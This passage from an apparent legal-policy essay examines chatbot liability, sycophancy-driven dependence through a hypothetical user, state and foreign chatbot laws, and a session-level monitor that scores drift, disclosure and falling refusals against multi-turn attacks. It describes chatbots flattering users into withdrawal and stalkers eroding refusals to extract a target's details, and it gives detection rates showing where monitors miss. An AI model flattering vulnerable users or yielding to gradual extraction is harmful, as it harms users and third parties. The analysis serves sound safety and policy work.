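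Other courts have rejected Section 230 defenses to design claims. In April 2026, the highest court in Massachusetts ruled unanimously that Section 230 did not block the state's suit over Instagram's allegedly addictive design, because the state wasn't trying to hold Meta liable for users' posts. It was the first state high court to consider the question, according to CP24's *Meta must face youth addiction lawsuit by Massachusetts, court rules* (2026). Goldman, in *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn’t Need to Repeal Section 230*, thinks the decision severely limits Section 230 in Massachusetts and may eliminate it there. In June, Judge Kuhl also rejected a Section 230 defense when she upheld the verdict in *K.G.M.*, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026).

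In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Meta and other companies had appealed too early and must wait until their cases end in the lower court, according to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026). The ruling let thousands of lawsuits continue without deciding whether Section 230 covers design. *Patterson* is now before New York's highest court, where the Knight Institute filed a brief in July, according to the institute's *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026).

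The Massachusetts and New York rulings conflict less than they seem to. Videos of any kind can keep a child awake, but it is hard to explain the Buffalo shooting without the racist content the gunman saw. Marta's case partly resembles each. She lost sleep, as the child did, but her withdrawal from her sister probably depended on what the chatbot wrote.

### Can a chatbot be too agreeable whatever it says?

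Marta could describe the defect in several ways, and each would require a court to judge something different.

| What Marta says was wrong | What the court would have to judge |
|---|---|
| Nothing limited how long or how late she could chat | The length and hour of sessions |
| The company trained the model on users' approval without testing the effects | How the company built and tested the model |
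| The chatbot shifted toward whatever she had just said | Whether replies agreed with her, but not whether they were right |
| The chatbot told her it was healthy to see less of people | Whether the advice was bad |

The last version would probably fail for the same reason as *Bogard*. The session limit looks safest, but it still carries a risk. In her 2023 order in the federal social media cases, Judge Gonzalez Rogers held that the First Amendment barred a claim about how often platforms sent their own notifications, because it would have made them change when and how much they spoke. A chatbot's replies are all the company's own output, so a compulsory limit might raise the same objection. A break prompt or an optional timer would interfere less with the company's speech.

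Engineers can measure a chatbot's agreeableness without deciding which advice is right. Suppose they ask it 100 times whether to skip a family dinner, posing as a user who wants to skip it, and it supports skipping 80 times. They then ask 100 times as an otherwise identical user who wants to go, and it supports skipping 30 times. The user's preference has changed how often it supports skipping by 50 percentage points, and that difference is its score. A chatbot that supported skipping 80 times in both tests and one that supported it five times in both would each score zero, although they usually give opposite advice.

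Somebody would have to read the replies to calculate the score, but that need not make the score a judgment of their content. In *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), the Supreme Court held that a city's stricter rules for signs advertising something located elsewhere did not count as regulation of content merely because an official had to read a sign to apply them.

But we can't tell from the measure how much agreement is too much. A chatbot that told everyone to cut off their families would score zero and still be dangerous. A good adviser would score above zero, because what a person wants is a legitimate reason to give her different advice. A jury that found 50 points excessive would probably base that on what the agreement had led to, and so would have to consider what the chatbot said. The problem is worse if the chatbot is truthful and flatters users only by choosing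 which facts to mention, since editors also choose among true facts.

A company could also argue that agreeing with users is its message, just as an author may write only comforting books. That argument would be reasonable for a companion app sold as endlessly supportive, but awkward for OpenAI, whose Model Spec discouraged sycophancy and which treated its chatbot's flattery in April 2025 as a mistake. Barrett's doubt about algorithms that give users whatever they will like also applies most clearly to a chatbot that flatters everyone, whatever they believe.

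The claim about training is therefore still Marta's best option. It can't avoid content entirely, because she would need the transcript to show that the agreement harmed her, but her evidence of the defect would come from the company's training records and test results.

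## Who must watch the whole conversation?

If a company never tested long conversations, Marta's lawyers will find no test results in its records. Legislators can prevent this by telling companies in advance what to test and watch for. California, New York, the European Union and China have written rules that apply to chatbots, but most of the specific duties protect children or people who mention suicide. Marta is an adult who never mentioned it.

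### Rules that protect adults too

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. Unlike earlier laws on disclosing bots, it lets private individuals sue, as National Law Review's *WHEN AI FEELS HUMAN* (2026) points out. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations, which probably includes ChatGPT. A company may not offer such a chatbot without a protocol for preventing content that promotes suicide or self-harm and for referring suicidal users to a crisis service. The law firm ZwillGen thinks this may force companies to monitor messages and replies in real time. But checking each message and reply separately might satisfy this requirement, and that would find nothing in Marta's chats.

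From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many crisis referrals their chatbots made. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier draft would instead have required the number of conversations in which the company detected suicidal thoughts, and the number in which the chatbot raised the subject first. Those figures would have been more useful. The number of referrals doesn't show how many suicidal users a company detected, so a company that reports 100,000 referrals could have detected 110,000 such users or a million.

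New York's companion law has been in force since November 5, 2025. The New York Legislature's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires companies to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help. Another section, the New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), requires companies to notify users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human, which Marta knew from the first day. According to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*, the attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations.

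California's AB 316 does not require companies to do anything in advance, but it removes a defense. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. A company can still make the arguments that would trouble Marta most: that it could not have foreseen the harm, that something else caused it, or that another company or the user was at fault.

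The EU's AI Act comes closer to the problem. Since February 2, 2025, it has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior in a way likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies even if the distortion was unintended. The Act's introductory notes, which guide courts but don't bind them, include "harms that may be accumulated over time". But a regulator would struggle to call the replies to Marta manipulative. The Act also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, but being lonely in a new city probably doesn't count.

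China's internet regulator went further in draft rules on human-like AI services, published in December 2025. The draft told companies to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, and to step in when they found extreme emotions or addiction. Companies could not make replacing social contact a design goal, and they had to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use. Marta needed companies to have a duty to assess dependence. But that duty also requires a company to form a view of every user's emotional state, which many people would find hard to accept even from a company they trusted.

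### Adam's Law and New York's ban

The strictest American rules protect children. In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots foreseeably capable of certain harmful conduct. He thought it might amount to a ban on children's use of chatbots, DLA Piper (2025) reports. On September 10, 2026, he signed a narrower bill, SB 1119, which its authors named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported it.

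The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), regulates replies, sessions and design together. Most of it applies from July 1, 2027. For users under 18, a company must:

- limit a continuous session to one hour and total use to two hours a day, turn off push notifications, and generally turn off memory of earlier conversations, unless a parent changes these settings;
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from flattering the child excessively, claiming a special understanding of the child, discouraging breaks or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support;
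- assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, and act to reduce them.

The rules on memory show that legislators considered long conversations. For users aged 16 or 17, a company may turn memory on by default only if it has effective controls to keep its safeguards from weakening, which may include limits on the number of turns. The law doesn't count information needed for a child's safety as memory, so a company can keep a record of warning signs even though the chatbot can't use what the child confided in past conversations to sound closer to them.

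The daily limit would have cut Adam's alleged use in March 2025 by almost half. It would not have helped Mathias Habib, who by his father's account talked to ChatGPT only occasionally. Only the law's rules on replies could have protected him, and a philosophical conversation about suffering might not break any of them.

Marta could benefit from the children's protections by accident. A company must either determine users' ages, mainly from information that phones and app stores supply, or give everyone those protections. If it chose the second option, the one-hour and two-hour limits would apply to Marta until the company knew she was an adult.

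Earlier versions of the bill included a general duty to ensure that a chatbot "does not pose an unreasonable risk" of certain harms to minors, and a right to seek punitive damages, according to digests published by CalMatters (2026). Neither is in the final law. The general duty would have suited cumulative harm best, because a pattern of acceptable replies can pose an unreasonable risk even if it breaks no specific rule. But the duty was vague, and a company could have had trouble telling in advance whether it was complying. In *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce called the March version an important step in the right direction but opposed it unless legislators amended it.

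Adam's Law also seems to leave a gap. It deletes SB 243's duties toward known minors, including reminding them every three hours to take a break. The law sets no date for the deletion, so it should take effect on January 1, 2027, like most California laws signed this year. The replacement duties start six months later. Companies will probably keep their reminders in the meantime, but this statute apparently won't require them to.

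New York's second law, signed on October 28, takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). It prohibits twelve categories of "unsafe" features for minors and for users whose age the company has not checked, and the attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors*). It covers general-purpose chatbots as well as companions. The banned features include flattery, simulated emotions and using something a child confided earlier (Brinsa, 2026, *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*).

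| Law | In force | What it mainly regulates | Whom it protects | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | January 1, 2026 | Design (a suicide protocol) | All users, with extra duties to minors | People injured by a violation |
| Adam's Law | Mostly July 1, 2027 | Replies, sessions and design | Under-18s | Public prosecutors and injured children |
| New York's 2025 law | November 5, 2025 | Design (a suicide protocol) and a notice during sessions | All users | Attorney general |
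| New York's 2026 law | January 1, 2027 | Design, including how the chatbot replies | Under-18s and users of unknown age | Attorney general |
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation | February 2, 2025 | Techniques and their likely outcome | Everyone | Public authorities |

Who can sue affects which harms become known. Under SB 243, an injured person can claim at least $1,000 for each violation. Under Adam's Law, a child can claim only actual damages, and emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A small harm to each of 100,000 children would bring few private suits, but it could cost a negligent company up to $500 million if a prosecutor sued.

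### How a session-level check works

None of these American laws requires a company to judge a conversation as a whole. The best-described method for doing so is the one Mishra and colleagues built to catch attackers. It runs alongside the chatbot and updates three signals after every turn.

The first is *drift*, which measures how far the conversation has moved from where it began. A small model turns the user's opening purpose and a summary of the current conversation into lists of numbers, called embeddings, that represent their meaning. Drift is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. It is 0 if they match and about 1 if they are unrelated, and it can reach 2.

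The second signal is *accumulated disclosure*, which measures how much the chatbot, rather than the user, has revealed. For each person or organization, the system keeps a list of facts that would be sensitive in combination, such as a name, employer, schedule and address. Each fact has a weight based on its sensitivity. The system multiplies the disclosed share of the total weight by the square of the fraction of facts disclosed. The last facts raise the score most because they complete the profile. If four facts matter equally, revealing two gives a score of 0.5 × 0.5² ≈ 0.13, three gives 0.42, and all four gives 1.

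The third signal, *falling refusals*, measures the trend in how often the chatbot has refused or hedged over roughly the last six turns. It is a number between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means no change and higher numbers mean refusals are becoming rarer. The researchers identified refusals with a list of keywords, a method that agreed with a trained safety model on only 11.5% of 200 turns.

The simplest version combines the signals in a weighted average:

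score = 0.35 × (drift ÷ 2) + 0.45 × disclosure + 0.20 × falling refusals

The system issues a warning when the score reaches 0.45. Suppose a stalker has steered a conversation until its drift is 0.6 and worn down the chatbot's refusals until that signal is 0.8. After the chatbot reveals two facts about his target, the score is about 0.32. A third fact raises it to just over 0.45, and the system issues the warning before he gets a fourth.

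Marta's chatbot reveals nothing sensitive about anyone, so disclosure is about 0. It never refuses her anything, so the refusal signal stays at 0.5. If her drift is 0.4, she scores 0.17. Even if she moved to a completely unrelated subject, she would score only about 0.28.

The neural network that did better than this average uses the three signals and five other measurements, such as the length of each reply and the score from an ordinary turn-level check. The table shows how often it scored a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless conversation. Guessing would give 50%.

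| Test conversations | How often the attack scored higher |
|---|---|
| Synthetic, built from a small set of templates | 99% |
| Synthetic, with more varied wording | 83% |
| Human-written attacks and real harmless chats | 92% |
| Synthetic attacks of a type left out of training | 34–100%, depending on the type |

The 92% is impressive for a network that had never seen a human-written attack, but ranking conversations is easier than deciding when to raise an alarm. At the alarm threshold the researchers had set using synthetic conversations, the network caught only 20.7% of the human-written attacks and wrongly flagged 1.8% of the harmless chats. To catch 90% of the attacks, it would have had to flag about 16% of the harmless chats.

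A company could also have a general language model read the whole transcript. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, perfectly separated the synthetic attacks from the harmless conversations. It cost about $0.0003 a session, or $300 for a million sessions, so money is not the main obstacle.

The obstacle is knowing what to look for. The last row of the table shows that the network did worse than chance on two of the five types of attack when it had not trained on them. This result is the most relevant to vulnerable users, because a chatbot's repeated agreement with a lonely person is less like the training data than any of those attacks. The synthetic conversations were also only eight turns long and the human-written ones three, whereas Marta's chats lasted seven weeks. The *EUDAIMONIA* benchmark concerns vulnerable users, but it leaves out the parts of Huang and colleagues' design code on notifications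 and time limits, because a single reply can't show whether a company follows them.

A check built for Marta would need different signals, such as how many nights a week she writes after two in the morning, how often she mentions seeing other people, and how often the chatbot disagrees with her. It should compare her with her own first weeks, since a nurse on night shifts might always write at three in the morning. Nobody has published a test of such a check on people like Marta. For some users, a simple count of flagged messages would be enough. An alarm set at ten a week would have gone off before Adam died, according to the Raines' count of his flagged messages.

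### What companies already do

Companies adopted several of these safeguards before any law required them. OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT in August 2025. In September it added parental controls, which let parents set quiet hours, turn off memory and receive an alert if the company thinks their child is in acute distress. It has since begun estimating users' ages from how they use ChatGPT. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters.

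OpenAI's safety summaries, described earlier, are the closest thing it has announced to a session-level check, though as of May 2026 they didn't cover gradual dependence. The October 2026 Model Spec's guidance on earlier conversations and memories may produce better replies, but it leaves the chatbot to evaluate its own conversation. If the chatbot has slipped into agreeing with Marta, it may treat her history as evidence that she wants agreement. A separate model outside the conversation is more likely to detect this pattern.

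Companies also test models on multi-turn conversations, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. They run these tests before release, mostly to find replies that break a rule. The tests are useful, but a company can't use them to identify which of its current users are in trouble.

These safeguards are voluntary, so a company can drop them. A session-level check that works would send away some of the heaviest users, who may be among the company's best customers. That is a good reason to require basic safeguards by law, as California has done for children.

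### What watching costs

People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, often because they believe nobody is watching. If they learn that software is assessing their state of mind, some will stop confiding, and those with the most to hide may stop first. A company can limit the damage by having software read the conversations, keeping short notes instead of full transcripts, and using the notes only for safety. Under Adam's Law, companies may use a child's personal information only for purposes such as providing the service, protecting safety and complying with the law. But even a short note that someone seemed suicidal in March is sensitive, and a court can order the company to produce it.

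Age checks also reduce privacy. To treat adults as adults, a company has to find out who they are, and in New York an adult who would rather not prove her age will get the child's version of the chatbot.

How much a false alarm matters depends on what happens next. If the chatbot asks Marta whether she has spoken to her sister lately, a mistake wastes a few seconds of her time. Mishra and colleagues recommend starting with a warning and a question about the user's purpose, then adding obstacles, then switching to a stricter model, and finally ending the session. Those steps make sense against someone trying to extract a dangerous recipe, but ending the session could be the worst thing to do when the user is in despair.

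Telling someone else is even riskier. A 15-year-old might confide that he is suicidal because he is gay and his parents would throw him out if they knew. An early draft of Adam's Law required companies to notify parents within 12 hours of signs of substantial risk, according to a California Legislature analysis. The final law applies only to a credible and imminent threat, and it lets the company connect the child directly to a crisis line instead. The text gives companies this choice, although Lecher reports that they will have to alert parents. A company must not notify a parent if doing so risks serious harm to the child, and if it notifies one, it must tell the child. The final version is better, but it leaves the company to guess from a chat log what a child's parents are like.

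Calling the police can be dangerous too, since American officers sent to check on someone in crisis have sometimes shot that person. In August 2025 OpenAI said that it might refer threats against other people to the police but was not referring cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. That distinction seems sensible. A gentler option for adults is to let them choose in advance a friend the company may contact. OpenAI said at the time that it was exploring this. Marta might have named her sister in the first week and removed her by the seventh, and a check could reasonably treat the removal as a warning sign.

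Legislators seem to have thought least about the comfort that users could lose. California's prosecutors can seek penalties if a company fails to take reasonable measures to keep its chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, but nobody can fine a company because its chatbot was cold to a frightened child. A cautious company will therefore train its chatbot to back away whenever a child is upset. The four-week study described earlier found signs of something similar in adults. Regulators could correct the imbalance by having companies test for both unhelpful coldness and flattery, and report the results.

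### Who checks the company?

A company that watches its users' conversations also decides what counts as a problem and whether to tell anyone. Reformers have proposed giving outsiders access to chat logs, requiring companies to report incidents, and naming an officer responsible for safety. Adam's Law contains a weak version of each.

Outside auditors must examine each chatbot that children can use, or each set of similar ones, by January 1, 2029, and every two years after that. They can see all the documents reasonably necessary for the audit, though the company may forbid them to copy anything. The attorney general gets a summary and can ask for the full report only for cause. An earlier draft would have sent the attorney general every full report, according to CalMatters. Companies with annual revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032. Even in its best month, Character.AI's revenue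 ran at only about $64 million a year, so a company of its size would be exempt until then.

An auditor can check whether a company followed the rules, but to find out whether its chatbot hurts people, researchers need the logs or at least answers drawn from them. They could ask the company, for example, whether people who received break reminders stayed off the app longer overnight, and get back only totals. This would protect privacy better than handing over transcripts, but someone independent, such as the auditor, would have to confirm that the company had run the analysis honestly. Adam's Law gives researchers no such access. It does require a company to keep certain records for at least three years when conversations indicate serious self-harm or a risk of it, if the company has alerted a parent or knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of the chats. New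 York's attorney general, by contrast, may be able to have a company's data destroyed as a penalty, Levy reports. A court should make sure that injured users have copies first.

Incident reports are cheaper to collect, and they can reveal a problem that nobody thought to study. From July 2027, companies will have to let outsiders report risks to children directly to them, and by 2028 the attorney general must set up a way for consumers to complain. But Adam's Law sets no deadline for a company to answer, and it doesn't require the company to tell the state about a death. A company could still send one reply and nothing more, as the woman suing over her stalker says OpenAI did. People are also more likely to report sudden, visible harm. Marta would not have reported her chatbot, because she liked it. Her sister might have, but she knew only that the phone calls had stopped.

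The auditor must assess how the company has designated and empowered the senior staff in charge of its safeguards. An officer must also confirm that the summary sent to the attorney general is accurate, though not under penalty of perjury. This falls short of what Dennis Thompson proposed, because the officer vouches only for the summary, not the chatbot. A stronger rule would require the officer to approve each release and give her the access and authority discussed earlier. She would also need to receive the incident reports and the researchers' findings. Otherwise, she could truthfully say she hadn't been told about a problem if her colleagues chose not to pass it on.

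Of the three proposals, access to logs would help most with cumulative harm, because only a comparison of many users over months can show whether a pattern of acceptable replies is hurting people. Companies also have the most reason to resist it, since the same comparison could be used against them in court. Legislators could make it easier to accept by providing that a company's decision to share data can't by itself count as proof of carelessness, while still letting plaintiffs use the data as evidence.
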